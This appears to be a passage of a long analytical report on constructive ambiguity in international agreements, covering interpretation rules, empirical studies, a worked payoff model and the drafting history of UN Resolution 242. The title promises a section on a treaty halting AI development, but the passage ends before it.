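# Constructive ambiguity in international agreements: how it secures consent, when it ends in deadlock, and what it means for a treaty halting AI development

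## What constructive ambiguity is and who decides what an agreed text means

In November 1967, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which made Israeli withdrawal from territories occupied in that year's war a principle of any Middle East peace but left out how much territory Israel had to give up. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament but set no deadline. The parties to the Good Friday Agreement, the April 1998 settlement of the Northern Ireland conflict, accepted both the disarmament of paramilitary groups and a power-sharing government but did not specify which had to come first.

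The people who drafted these texts knew that they disagreed about the missing point, and they reached agreement by choosing words that each side could read in its own way. Diplomats call this practice constructive ambiguity. A standard dictionary of diplomacy, quoted in *Norm-instability as a Strategy in International Lawmaking* (Martínez Esponda, 2023), defines it as "the deliberate use of ambiguous language on a sensitive issue" for some political purpose. That definition would also cover an evasive press statement, so a narrower one fits agreements better. In this report, open wording is any wording that leaves a matter unsettled, and constructive ambiguity is open wording that negotiators choose on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept one text.

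The phrase "constructive ambiguity" is "generally attributed" to Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State in the 1970s (Byers 2021, *Still agreeing to disagree*). He certainly used it often in the talks that followed the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Israeli troops had advanced after the ceasefire of October 22 and encircled an Egyptian army, and the Security Council demanded that they go back. In the agreement of November 11, Egypt and Israel promised immediate talks to settle "the question of the return to the October 22 positions", as part of a deal to separate their forces. Egypt read this as a commitment to return to the October lines, while Israel read it as a commitment to discuss a separation of forces, in which the October lines might never come up. The talks continued, and in January 1974 the two governments agreed on new lines that made the old ones irrelevant.

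### Kinds of open wording

Diplomats use "ambiguity" loosely, for several things that linguists and lawyers have reason to keep apart:

- Ambiguity in the strict sense is wording with two or more distinct meanings, like the Egyptian–Israeli clause of 1973.
- Vagueness is wording with a blurred boundary, so that borderline cases have no clear answer. In the *Shanghai Communique* (1972) the United States promised to reduce its forces on Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes", and nobody could say how calm the area had to be before a given unit went home.
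- Generality is wording that names a broad class and so covers members nobody listed. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925 states banned the use of poisonous gases in war as a class, including gases that no chemist had yet made.
- Silence is the absence of any wording on the disputed point. Israel's raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976, to free hostages, prompted a 1979 convention against hostage-taking. As Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, recounts, its drafters avoided the question of whether a state may mount such a rescue on foreign soil.
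- Deferral is an express decision to settle a matter later, by a named body or procedure. In the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, the members wrote a clause on patents for plants and animals and committed themselves to review it after four years.

Wording is ambiguous, rather than vague, if someone can write out its competing readings as separate clear sentences and ask the parties to pick one. Vague wording has no such set of readings, so somebody would have to decide exactly what it covers.

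Vagueness and generality are easier to confuse, because both make a rule less precise. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" is vague because, although a car is plainly a vehicle, a bicycle or a child's toy car may or may not be one, and the rule's wording doesn't settle the question. The word is also general, meaning that it covers a broad range of things. Suppose the park's managers had written their rule in 1885 and banned "horse-drawn carriages". The rule would not have covered the first motor car, which appeared a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered it without amendment, since almost everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle.

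A rule can be broad or vague without being both. A ban on "large horse-drawn carriages" is narrow but vague, because people will disagree about what counts as "large". A ban on "anything with wheels" is fairly precise but very broad, covering even prams. The distinction matters for agreements that have to last, and experimental evidence from lawyers suggests that readers' interpretations converge when wording is general and diverge when it is vague.

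Negotiators can also leave a matter open by putting two clear but conflicting statements side by side. Byers cites the UN General Assembly, which in 1975 adopted two resolutions on Korea on the same day and under the same number. In one, the armistice "remains indispensable" to peace in the area, while in the other, no lasting peace is possible as long as the armistice stays as it is. The TRIPS clause is a milder example, since members may refuse to patent plants but must protect plant varieties, by patents or by some other effective system.

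### When an ambiguity counts as constructive

Ambiguity in an agreement is constructive only if the drafters left a point open on purpose, the parties knew they disagreed about it, and they accepted the text because it left the point open.

An accidental ambiguity is not constructive ambiguity. Byers regards unintended ambiguity as almost inevitable when delegates have to settle complicated matters under time pressure. The parties can correct a word they agree is wrong, but a gap may survive for decades if they never thought about the matter. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense against an "armed attack" without specifying who the attacker must be. The records of the 1945 San Francisco conference indicate, according to Martínez Esponda, that the delegates never discussed it. Since about 1969 states have claimed a right of self-defense against armed groups as well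 as against other states, and many governments have preferred neither to accept nor to reject the claim. These governments have found the gap useful, but the drafters did not use it to secure anyone's consent in 1945.

The word "acknowledges", in two joint statements by the United States and China, shows how the other conditions work. President Richard Nixon and Premier Zhou Enlai issued the *Shanghai Communique* at the end of Nixon's visit in February 1972, when Washington still recognized the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. In much of it, the two governments unambiguously set out their opposing views one after the other. The Chinese side declared that Taiwan was a province of China and its "liberation" an internal affair. The US side declared that it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait "maintain there is but one China" with Taiwan as part of it, and that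 it "does not challenge that position".

To acknowledge a claim can mean to admit that it is true or merely to note that someone makes it. The second meaning fits the sentence better, because the Americans acknowledged what Chinese people maintained. The sentence also left open which government was the government of China, at a time when Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be. All three conditions hold here. Kissinger and his Chinese counterpart, Qiao Guanhua, went over the Taiwan passage phrase by phrase, so the wording was deliberate. The disagreement is printed a few lines above it. And it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting an American denial of its claim, or Nixon signing an endorsement of it. Kissinger later called it foolish to suggest that the United States had recognized Beijing's claim to the island.

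The United States used the same English verb seven years later, when the two governments established diplomatic relations in January 1979. In the *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China* (1979), it "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan. Michel Oksenberg, a China specialist on the White House staff, then discovered that the verb in the Chinese text had changed. In his memorandum *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, Oksenberg (1979) reported that the Chinese version of 1972 had rendered "acknowledge" as *renshidao*, roughly "to be aware". The new version had *chengren*, which many linguists would take as a stronger acceptance. (Some later accounts date *chengren* to 1972, which the memorandum contradicts.) Officials in Washington had worked entirely from the English text and never saw the Chinese. An American diplomat in Beijing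 noticed the new verb before the announcement, but his office did not tell Washington, partly because Chinese officials said the choice of verb made no difference and several dictionaries supported this.

So the constructive ambiguity of 1979 lay in the English sentence and not, at least on the American side, in the mismatch between the two languages. The officials who approved the text did not know about the mismatch, so it cannot have been their reason for accepting the text. An ambiguity is even less constructive when one party hides its reading and lets the other agree without knowing it. In the worst cases, where one negotiating state has used fraud to get another to join a treaty, a separate legal rule lets the deceived state disown its consent.

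Intention is usually the hardest condition to prove, because negotiators seldom write down that they meant to be unclear. Byers tries to prove it for Resolution 1441, in which the Security Council warned Iraq in November 2002 of "serious consequences" if it did not cooperate with weapons inspectors. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they argued that the Council had authorized the invasion, which France and Russia denied. The resolution's text can support either position. The Council recalled its 1990 authorization of force and found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, but it left out "all necessary means", its usual phrase for permitting war. It promised to meet and "consider" any further breach, without making clear whether a new decision had to follow.

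Governments that badly wanted to secure or block an authorization had spent eight weeks on those five pages, and Byers infers that they left the gaps knowingly. This is a good inference, but it rests on the text. More direct evidence comes from press reports that the French ambassador in Washington urged the Americans in February 2003 to give up on a second resolution and "agree to disagree". Those reports appeared after the war had begun, and they are better evidence of French thinking in February than of what fifteen governments meant in November. Byers adds that each government probably believed its own reading was legally correct. Governments can use constructive ambiguity in good faith, as long as they know that the other side reads the words differently.

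An ambiguity is "constructive" if it helped get a text agreed, though it may still end in a quarrel or a war. In *Still agreeing to disagree*, which also covers later resolutions on Libya and Syria, Byers rejects the view that deliberate ambiguity is a "design weakness". That is a judgment about results, so it needs separate evidence.

The term "constructive ambiguity" is often also used for a related idea, the "dilatory" formula compromise, which the German jurist Carl Schmitt described in 1928 when writing about the Weimar constitution of 1919. He argued that on questions such as the place of the churches in schools, the parties had found a formula that satisfied every contradictory demand and put off the decision, without compromising at all. Constructive ambiguity includes such formulas but is wider. In Resolution 242, for example, the Council settled that Israel should withdraw as part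 of a peace, but left the extent open. Schmitt was also writing about a state, with a legislature that could make the postponed decision later. Parties to an international agreement often have no such body, and some of them may hope that the decision is never made.

The other related concept is a government's policy of keeping its own intentions unclear. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* contrasts this with constructive ambiguity, which parties practice by consent. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. American presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would defend Taiwan, and in May 2026 Donald Trump recounted that Xi Jinping had asked him directly and that he had answered, "I do not talk about that". Xi has not agreed to this ambiguity, and it involves no shared text that the two could read differently.

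### What a text can leave open

In practice, the quarrels that follow an open text tend to concern one or more of four things:

- Extent, or how much a party must do or give up. In Resolution 242 this is the amount of territory.
- Standard of performance, or what counts as having done it. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to try, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to achieve the outcome. Parties to the NPT dispute which of the two Article VI contains.
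- Order of steps, or who has to move first. In the Good Friday Agreement the doubt was whether paramilitary groups had to disarm before their political allies could enter government.
- Who interprets, or whose reading settles a dispute about the rest.

The last of these affects how the others can be settled. Suppose two states agree that one of them will withdraw "to a secure line" and that a named arbitrator will draw the line if they cannot agree on it. The extent of the withdrawal is still undecided when they sign, but they have a way to settle it. The arbitrator is an authoritative interpreter, a person or body whose reading the parties have agreed to accept. Without one, the parties must settle the meaning between themselves, with only general rules of interpretation to guide them.

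### The rules for reading a treaty

Those rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement that took effect in 1980. Courts treat the rules as customary law, which binds states generally, so they also apply them to older treaties such as the NPT and to countries that never joined the Convention, including the United States.

*The Travaux of Travaux* (Mortenson, 2013) reproduces the two main articles. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their "ordinary meaning", in their context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the whole text, with its preamble and annexes, and any side agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that "establishes the agreement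 of the parties", and other relevant rules of international law. If the parties meant a word in a special sense, that sense prevails. Article 32 lets the interpreter use the drafting records and the circumstances in which the treaty was made to confirm a meaning, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the text "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to an absurd result.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the drafting records deserve. On the conventional view, an interpreter should turn to them last, and not at all if the text seems clear. Mortenson studied the Convention's own drafting history and concluded that its drafters did not intend this restriction. They repeatedly voted down attempts to limit the use of the records to unclear texts, and they expected anyone with a seriously contested case to consult them. Practice seems to support this, since lawyers on all sides look at the records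 whatever their theory.

The dispute matters less when the drafters left the wording open on purpose. The drafting records then mostly show that the parties disagreed, which was already known. On Mortenson's account, the interpreter looks for the text's meaning as the original parties understood it, but here they had no common understanding. Ordinary meaning does not help much when both readings are ordinary. Later practice does not settle the meaning either if each state has acted on its own reading, because opposite practices establish no agreement.

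The rules of interpretation can still favor one reading of an ambiguous text. Drafting records can show that negotiators rejected a proposal. Britain, for example, argued that some Security Council members had wanted Resolution 1441 to require a further decision before any use of force, and had not got it. A treaty's purpose can also favor one reading. Byers expects the duty to protect plant varieties in TRIPS to outweigh the permission to exclude plants from patents, because the agreement's purpose is to spread intellectual property rules. States that accept an ambiguous clause believing that it preserves their position may find that the rest of the treaty supports a different reading.

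A court with jurisdiction will also not return the question to the parties. The legal scholar Philip Allott called a treaty "a disagreement reduced to writing", but judges deciding a case must give the words some meaning. Many treaty lawyers think it irrelevant that the drafters hoped nobody would ever have to do so. In their view, a deliberate ambiguity lasts only until someone with authority has to rule on it.

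Article 33 deals with treaties in several languages. Each official version counts equally unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and the interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in all of them. If a difference remains after applying the other rules, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. This helps more with accidents of translation than with differences that delegations wanted, as some did between the English and French versions of Resolution 242. Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on one controlling text. Oksenberg had no such clause to rely on in 1979. He suggested replying to critics that both sides had negotiated in English, that the United States had signed nothing, and that Britain had accepted *chengren* in its own communiqué and still translated it as "acknowledge".

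### Resolutions, political accords and the missing judge

His second reply depends on the difference between treaties and other agreed texts. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds those that consent to it. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties. A joint communiqué normally records positions and intentions, and a government that departs from it faces political consequences.

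Costelloe and Fitzmaurice, in *Interpretation of Secondary Instruments in International Law*, class a Security Council resolution as a secondary instrument, a document that a body adopts under powers from a treaty and that is not itself a treaty. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution can bind states that had no vote on it, though the Council also makes non-binding recommendations. The International Court of Justice held in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo that the Vienna rules offer guidance for reading resolutions, but that an interpreter must also consider what Council members said when they voted, the Council's other resolutions on the subject, and the later practice of UN bodies and the states concerned. Delegates' statements are therefore more prominent than they usually are with a treaty, and if delegates contradicted one another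 at the vote, each side can quote statements that support its reading.

The Good Friday Agreement has two parts. One is a treaty between Britain and Ireland, to which the Vienna rules apply. The other is an accord among the two governments and Northern Ireland's political parties, and political parties cannot make treaties. The governments annexed this accord to their treaty and promised to support it, so an interpreter can read it as part of the treaty's context. But party leaders made the disputed promises about weapons as political commitments to one another, which they could not enforce in an international court.

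Even between states, courts rarely settle what a text means. Martínez Esponda attributes this to the structure of international law, which has no central legislature and no courts with general authority, so most legal questions never get a conclusive answer. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and many have not, or have excluded the subjects that matter most to them. No court had jurisdiction over the dispute about Resolution 1441. The Security Council can explain its own resolutions, but that takes nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, any of which may have preferred the text unclear. The parties to a treaty can always agree later on what it means, and Article 31 gives such an agreement weight, but they are the same parties that could not agree when they negotiated the text.

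A clause naming an interpreter is the obvious remedy, but it can fail if it depends on the parties' cooperation. The Allies' 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent disputes to three-member commissions, with one member from each side and a neutral third. If the two sides could not agree on the third, the UN Secretary-General could choose one. When a dispute arose over human rights, the three governments declined to appoint anyone, and the commissions never met. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the governments were obliged to appoint their members, and later that the Secretary-General could not do it for them, because the treaties let him fill only the neutral seat.

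## Why negotiators agree on words they read differently

Negotiators who leave a point open usually know that no court will settle it for them. The case for doing it anyway has four premises:

- If they insisted on exact wording, they would get no agreement now.
- An agreement that leaves one point open brings benefits at once.
- The open point may become easier to settle later, or stop mattering.
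- Each leader can defend the text at home.

All four can be true of one negotiation and false of another.

### Exact wording and the chance of a deal

The case for ambiguous wording largely depends on the parties being unable to get an exact text with a little more effort. Sometimes they plainly cannot. Suppose two governments claim the same strip of land, and neither would survive in office if it gave the land up. Any sentence precise enough to draw the border would show which government had lost, so that government could not accept it.

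Even asking for precision can be risky. The economist Rasmusen notes that when one party proposes an extra clause in a contract, the other may suspect that the proposer knows something they don't. Similarly, a government that asks for an exact definition of a permitted exception may lead others to ask why it expects to use that exception.

Nobody can observe the precisely worded agreement that negotiators might otherwise have reached. Negotiators facing a deadline have a strong incentive to call a point insoluble, since a vague phrase takes less work than another month of bargaining. They might have won agreement with a concession elsewhere, or settled for a smaller deal in exact terms. The people who chose the words are not neutral witnesses either. Lord Caradon, the British diplomat who drafted Resolution 242, was still defending his text years later.

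Ratification records provide some independent evidence, mostly on environmental treaties. *Agree to Disagree* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) reviews the main studies. Bernauer and colleagues compared 211 global environmental treaties and found that precise obligations deterred countries from joining. Precise rules on monitoring and enforcement did not, perhaps because governments expected those rules not to be applied. Spilker and Koubi studied the decisions of 160 countries on 220 agreements between 1950 and 2000 and also found that precision deterred ratification. These studies cover only treaties that negotiators finished, so they can't show how many precise drafts were abandoned during negotiations.

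Kassab and Zaki also built a model of who wants imprecise terms. Each country knows how well its own administration can turn a policy into lower emissions, but not how well the others can. A mediator chooses how precise to make the treaty. Precise terms push members toward the cooperative policy, but they also expose members that fall short, which embarrasses the mediator too. If most countries have capable administrations, a precise treaty attracts more members than a vague one, because each country expects the others to deliver. If most have weak administrations, or if capacity is spread evenly from weak to strong, a precise treaty attracts fewer. In the evenly spread case, a mediator who cares more about avoiding visible failure writes a vaguer treaty.

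Kassab and Zaki's own data add less. Using data for 1980 to 2018 on five ozone and climate agreements, they found that vagueness was associated with fewer ratifications, which would count against the first premise. But they set a country's vagueness score for each treaty to the treaty's vagueness if the country had ratified it and to zero if it had not, so the score already depends on the decision they were using it to explain. They used the same score to find that vagueness was associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions, even though two of the five agreements concern the ozone layer.

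Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, drew a random sample of UN-registered treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The average agreement was "somewhat precise", and economic agreements were far more precise than human rights agreements. Koremenos argues that governments deliberately choose features such as precision to suit the problem and the number and variety of states involved. That fits the idea that disagreement leads to loose wording. Subject matter could also explain the gap, since it is easier to list every tariff in a trade treaty than every form of cruel treatment in a human rights treaty.

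States also protect themselves differently in human rights treaties. Of these treaties, 32 percent had at least one reservation (a state's declaration that a certain provision will not bind it) when they took effect, compared with 1 percent of economic agreements. Reservations are an alternative to vague wording. The provision still binds the other states as written, and the state that objects has to identify itself.

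### What a partial agreement is worth

The second premise is that governments will carry out a loosely worded promise at least in part. Many diplomats and scholars accept it. They expect firm language to change behavior most, flexible language to change it somewhat, and silence to change nothing.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, tested that expectation. The test is difficult because negotiators tend to save flexible language for controversial points, so if states then neglect those points, the cause could be the wording or the controversy. Linos and Pegram found an agreement without this problem, the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding UN text on how countries should design national human rights institutions. A handful of people who did not represent states chose its contents in three days with little information. They stated some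 safeguards firmly, worded others loosely and left others out. The three groups had been about equally common and controversial, and experts had considered them about equally valuable.

The researchers then recorded 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. Among institutions founded after 1991, the firmly worded safeguards were much more common than the rest, and the loosely worded ones were no more common than those the drafters had omitted. The researchers also compared institutions from before and after 1991 and found that loosely worded safeguards had become rarer in authoritarian states. This test is less secure because the countries differ. Their case studies suggest how this happened. Campaigners used the firm clauses to press politicians, while politicians cited the loose ones to justify leaving out safeguards that neighboring countries had.

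Linos and Pegram attribute the pattern to how easily outsiders can check each promise. If a state promises to destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical and destroys 500, anyone can see that it has fallen short. If it promised to destroy "substantial quantities", it can argue that 500 tons is enough. A government that wants credit for little effort will therefore concentrate on the clauses that others can check. Linos has since warned that the Paris climate agreement may draw effort toward its firm duties on cutting emissions and away from its loose ones on adapting to climate change.

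This is strong evidence against the idea that a vague commitment produces partial compliance. It is weaker evidence against constructive ambiguity as a way to win consent. No government's consent depended on the flexible clauses in the Paris Principles, so they are a clean test of wording but can't show what a flexible clause adds when consent is at stake. A clause that everyone ignores may still have been worth including if some state would otherwise have rejected the firm clauses beside it. Human rights is also a field in which states have little reason to punish one another's failures. Negotiators should probably count the benefits of the firm clauses and expect little from the flexible one.

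Papić (2021), in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, makes a somewhat stronger case for open clauses. She argues that states differ so much that international law will always contain indeterminate rules, and that such rules allow at least minimal regulation where states could not otherwise agree. Her main example is the duty to negotiate on disarmament in the NPT. A plain duty to disarm would probably have driven the nuclear powers out of the treaty or led them to disregard it. The vaguer duty keeps them in, and it gives states without nuclear weapons a standard to cite when they complain, so they have less reason to leave. Drawing on the legal scholars Jeremy Waldron and Monica Hakimi, Papić also sees value in disputes over what a shared rule means, because governments still have to justify themselves in its terms.

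Papić acknowledges the standard objections. The international lawyer Thomas Franck held that an unclear rule makes disobedience easier to justify, and Martti Koskenniemi warned that vague clauses leave too much room for political abuse. Papić does not recommend vagueness where clarity is possible, and she thinks arguing over a vague clause is useful only if states do it within the framework of international law. Her defense is strongest as an explanation of why states stay in a treaty, but a treaty can survive for a long time while one side keeps complaining and the other does nothing.

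### Leaving a question for later

Time sometimes solves the problem, as it did with the Egyptian–Israeli dispute over the October 22 lines, but it can also make a dispute harder to settle. Each side acts on its own reading, spends money on it and comes to treat it as a right, and the side that prefers the current situation has no reason to reopen the question.

Contract theory can help explain when parties benefit from leaving a question for later. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis 2006) divides the costs of a contract into front-end and back-end costs. Front-end costs come from trying to foresee what might happen, deciding what each party should do in each case, bargaining and drafting. Back-end costs come from disputes, and include evidence, lawyers and the risk that the judge gets it wrong. If a buyer orders a widget "weighing ten pounds", a court only has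 to find out what it weighed, but if the contract calls for "merchantable quality", the court must first decide which facts show quality and whether weight is one of them.

Vague terms thus shift work from drafting a contract to enforcing it, and some of that work never has to be done. The parties pay to resolve only the contingency that occurs, and they may settle before trial. This helps explain why such terms are so common in business. Scott and Triantis searched 24,965 contracts in a database and found "best efforts" in 17 percent and "reasonable" in 53 percent.

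Vague wording can let the parties leave the choice of a standard until a dispute arises. When the Falstaff brewery bought a rival brand, Ballantine, it agreed to pay a royalty on every barrel and to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The seller later sued, and the judge measured Falstaff's efforts against the sales of two comparable brewers, a yardstick nobody had needed to choose in advance. Exact wording can fail too if circumstances change. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published listing for a grade of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation caused the listing to drift away from the market price, and the court declined to substitute another measure.

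Scott and Triantis add that hindsight helps if the uncertainty is resolved before anyone has to perform, a condition that matters well beyond business. If a party must act before learning the standard, a later ruling comes too late to guide it.

The analogy between contracts and treaties fails in two ways. Scott and Triantis assume that a court will resolve disputes, whereas states mostly have to settle them with the same opponents they negotiated against. Also, two companies that write "best efforts" generally want the same thing and use the phrase to avoid spelling it out. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, treats this balancing of drafting costs against enforcement costs as the traditional theory of vague terms. Parties who use constructive ambiguity have often already thought the matter through, and they leave it out because their answers conflict. This avoids a dispute during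 the negotiations, but the dispute may return later and be worse.

Parties may have a reason to leave a term out even when they read the contract the same way. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, showed that when a court cannot verify some part of a party's performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even if a court could easily check them. Suppose a restaurant buys vegetables from a farm, and a court can count the crates delivered but can't judge how fresh the vegetables were last month. If the contract fixes the number of crates for a year, the restaurant can't cut its order when the lettuce arrives wilted. Leaving the number open lets the restaurant order less the next week, which gives the farmer a reason to deliver fresh vegetables.

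*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2014) tested this idea in a laboratory experiment where buyers offered sellers contracts for goods of varying quality. When a computer could enforce any quality level exactly, 81 percent of trades used complete contracts. When it could enforce only certain levels, and each pair had an 80 percent chance of trading again after every round, about 65 percent of trades used contracts that left out even terms the computer could have enforced for free. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, most trades went back to complete contracts, which suggests that discretion was useful only if the parties expected to keep trading.

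Some diplomatic wording fits this logic. The United States tied its troop reductions on Taiwan to the level of tension in the area, so it kept control of their pace and could use it to respond to Chinese conduct that no treaty could have measured. But this works only if both sides know who holds the discretion. If each believes the text lets it decide, the open term is likely to cause a dispute and gives neither side reliable leverage.

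### Defending the text at home

Leaders who negotiate abroad also have to satisfy a cabinet, a party or an armed movement at home. Ambiguous wording lets each leader present the same text as consistent with what they have always said.

Security Council Resolution 2249 worked this way for governments fighting the Islamic State. In November 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, the Council called on states "to take all necessary measures" in the territory the group held in Syria and Iraq. Those words normally signal permission to use force, but the Council neither authorized force nor decided that anyone should use it. According to Papić, Russia could go on relying on the Syrian government's consent, and the United States, Britain and France on self-defense. None of them had to change its legal case, and the vote was unanimous. Syria still regarded the Western strikes as unlawful, but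 the resolution made that complaint harder to press, so wording that was neutral among the legal theories helped the Western governments against Syria.

When leaders publicly defend different readings of the same text, their supporters come to rely on those readings, and a later compromise looks like a betrayal or an admission that the leader misled them. Opponents can also quote the other side's reading. Tony Blair, the British prime minister who helped negotiate the Good Friday Agreement, later admitted that its ambiguity about weapons had been deliberate, which is unlikely to have reassured people who had voted for the agreement based on one reading of it.

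Defenders of ambiguity reply that a leader who comes home with nothing may lose to someone who opposes any deal. They also argue that if the agreement brings visible benefits before the dispute over its wording resurfaces, more people will have something to lose by then. This is plausible where the benefits arrive quickly and reach the doubters, but risky otherwise.

### A worked example

The premises pull in different directions, and a small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on each. Let *a* be the chance that the parties reach agreement, *b* the yearly benefit of the deal, *h* the yearly chance that a dispute over wording ends it, *D* the cost of that rupture, and *q* the yearly chance that something else ends it. A deal that can end in either way lasts 1/(*h* + *q*) years on average. Each of those years brings the benefit *b*, less the expected cost of a rupture, *hD*.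 The expected value at the start of negotiations is therefore

*a*(*b* − *hD*)/(*h* + *q*).

Let *b* = 10, *D* = 20 and *q* = 0.05. Exact wording has a 30 percent chance of being accepted and causes no disputes, while vague wording has a 90 percent chance of being accepted.

| Wording | *a* | *h* | Average life if agreed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3 | 0 | 20 years | 60 |
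| Vague, disputes rare | 0.9 | 0.02 | 14 years | about 123 |
| Vague, disputes frequent | 0.9 | 0.15 | 5 years | about 32 |

With these numbers, vague wording is the better choice as long as the yearly chance of a dispute that ends the deal stays below about 8 percent. The frequency of these disputes matters more here than the harm they do. At 15 percent a year, the vague deal would be worth only 45 even if the rupture did no harm, because the deal ends so soon. At 2 percent, the harm from a rupture would have to exceed 26 years of benefits before exact wording became the better choice.

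The result also depends on the claim that exact wording would have failed. If its chance of acceptance were 60 percent, the exact deal would be worth 120, and vagueness would have almost no advantage. The model also assumes that both deals bring the same yearly benefit. If governments neglect vague promises, as Linos and Pegram found, and the vague deal brings only 5 a year, its value falls to about 59 even when disputes are rare.

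The model's other omissions do not all favor the same option. It has no renegotiation, so a failed attempt at exact wording is final, and so is every rupture. In practice, negotiators can try again, which favors exact wording, and they can repair a disputed clause, which favors vague wording. In the model, the chance of a dispute is also the same every year, although in practice it may fall as a question loses importance or jump when a deadline forces someone to act. Benefits in the twentieth year count as much as benefits in the first, which favors the exact deal because it lasts longer.

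Most importantly, the model considers only the parties' combined payoff. Suppose an exact deal would split a yearly benefit of 10 evenly. Under a vague deal, the first party gets 9 because it holds whatever the text leaves open, and the second party bears all the losses from a rupture. If disputes are frequent, the first party's expected value is about 41 under the vague deal and 30 under the exact one, so it prefers the vague deal even though the combined value is much lower. The second party loses 9 on average under the vague deal, but it might still sign if it wrongly believed that disputes would be rare, because it would then expect to gain about 8.

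Economists have found a similar imbalance in contracts that one side designs. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) proves that a party can gain by writing a deliberately ambiguous contract when the other party plans for the worst outcome the terms allow, and that this gain has no upper limit. Governments negotiate their texts jointly, so the result does not carry over directly, but it gives a negotiator reason to ask who proposed the open wording and who benefits while it stays open.

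## Resolution 242: withdrawal without a stated extent

In six days in June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and captured territory more than three times its own size. It took the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. The lines its army had crossed were mostly armistice lines from 1949. The armistice agreements expressly did not treat these as political boundaries, though the line in Sinai followed an older international border. No Arab state recognized Israel. The Arab governments wanted Israel to leave the captured land before any peace talks, and Israel refused to leave without peace treaties.

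Resolution 242, which the Security Council adopted on November 22, is a single sentence of fewer than 300 words. The Council affirmed that a lasting peace should rest on two principles: "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and an end to belligerency, with every state in the area free to live in peace "within secure and recognized boundaries". The preamble emphasizes "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". The French version calls for withdrawal "des territoires occupés", which ordinarily means "from *the* occupied territories". Neither version specifies a withdrawal line, a date or an order of steps, and neither names the Palestinians, who appear only as a "refugee problem". The Council also asked the UN Secretary-General to send a representative to the region to promote an agreement.

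### How the Council arrived at the wording

In July the General Assembly had voted on two drafts that demanded a complete withdrawal, and neither won the necessary two-thirds. The Canadian law professor Lynk (2007), in *Conceived in Law*, describes five drafts that then circulated among the Security Council's members in November:

| Sponsor | Israeli forces to withdraw | Territory taken by war |
|---|---|---|
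| Latin American states (text from July) | from "all the territories" occupied | states should not recognize it |
| India, Mali and Nigeria | from "all the territories" occupied | inadmissible |
| United States | "from occupied territories" | no mention |
| Britain | "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" | inadmissible (in the preamble) |
| Soviet Union | to the positions held before June 5 | inadmissible |

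Israel indicated that it would not cooperate with a peace envoy sent under the Indian text. The Arab states disliked the American text, and the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, tried to win them over with private promises. According to the US State Department's history of the crisis, he assured King Hussein of Jordan in early November that Washington favored giving him back the West Bank, with small changes to the boundary. Secretary of State Dean Rusk confirmed this assurance. Ashton (2015), in *Searching for a Just and Lasting Peace*, found in the archives that an American official then put the promise in writing, and that Hussein asked President Lyndon Johnson to stand behind it. Johnson said it was difficult to be precise in one part of the resolution and not in the others. Hussein pointed out that he would be giving up protective language in return for a promise and withheld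 his support.

Ashton thinks distrust of the Americans mattered more here than the words on withdrawal. That seems right, because Egypt and Jordan soon went along with a British text whose withdrawal clause was almost as open to interpretation. The Arab delegations trusted its author, Lord Caradon, who had served in Palestine under British rule and spoke Arabic.

Caradon started from the American draft and, to reassure the Arab states, added the phrase "in the recent conflict" and the preamble's statement on acquiring territory by war. In *Resolution 242* (2002), the British lawyer McHugo traced both additions in the British mission's files. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, objected that "in the recent conflict" turned the principle into "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map". The American, Canadian and Danish delegates went to Caradon together and asked him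 to delete both additions, but he kept them.

Eban had more success in keeping "the" and "all" from appearing before "territories", as he had insisted when he vetted the American draft in October. Gideon Rafael, Israel's ambassador to the UN, later wrote that Caradon tried to add "the" and gave up under American and Israeli pressure. The Soviet Union wanted "all". According to Israeli accounts, Premier Alexei Kosygin asked Johnson for the word and Johnson refused. The State Department's summary mentions only a letter from Kosygin urging immediate withdrawal, to which Johnson replied that he would vote for the British draft. On November 20 the Soviet delegation submitted its own stronger text, but never asked for a vote on it.

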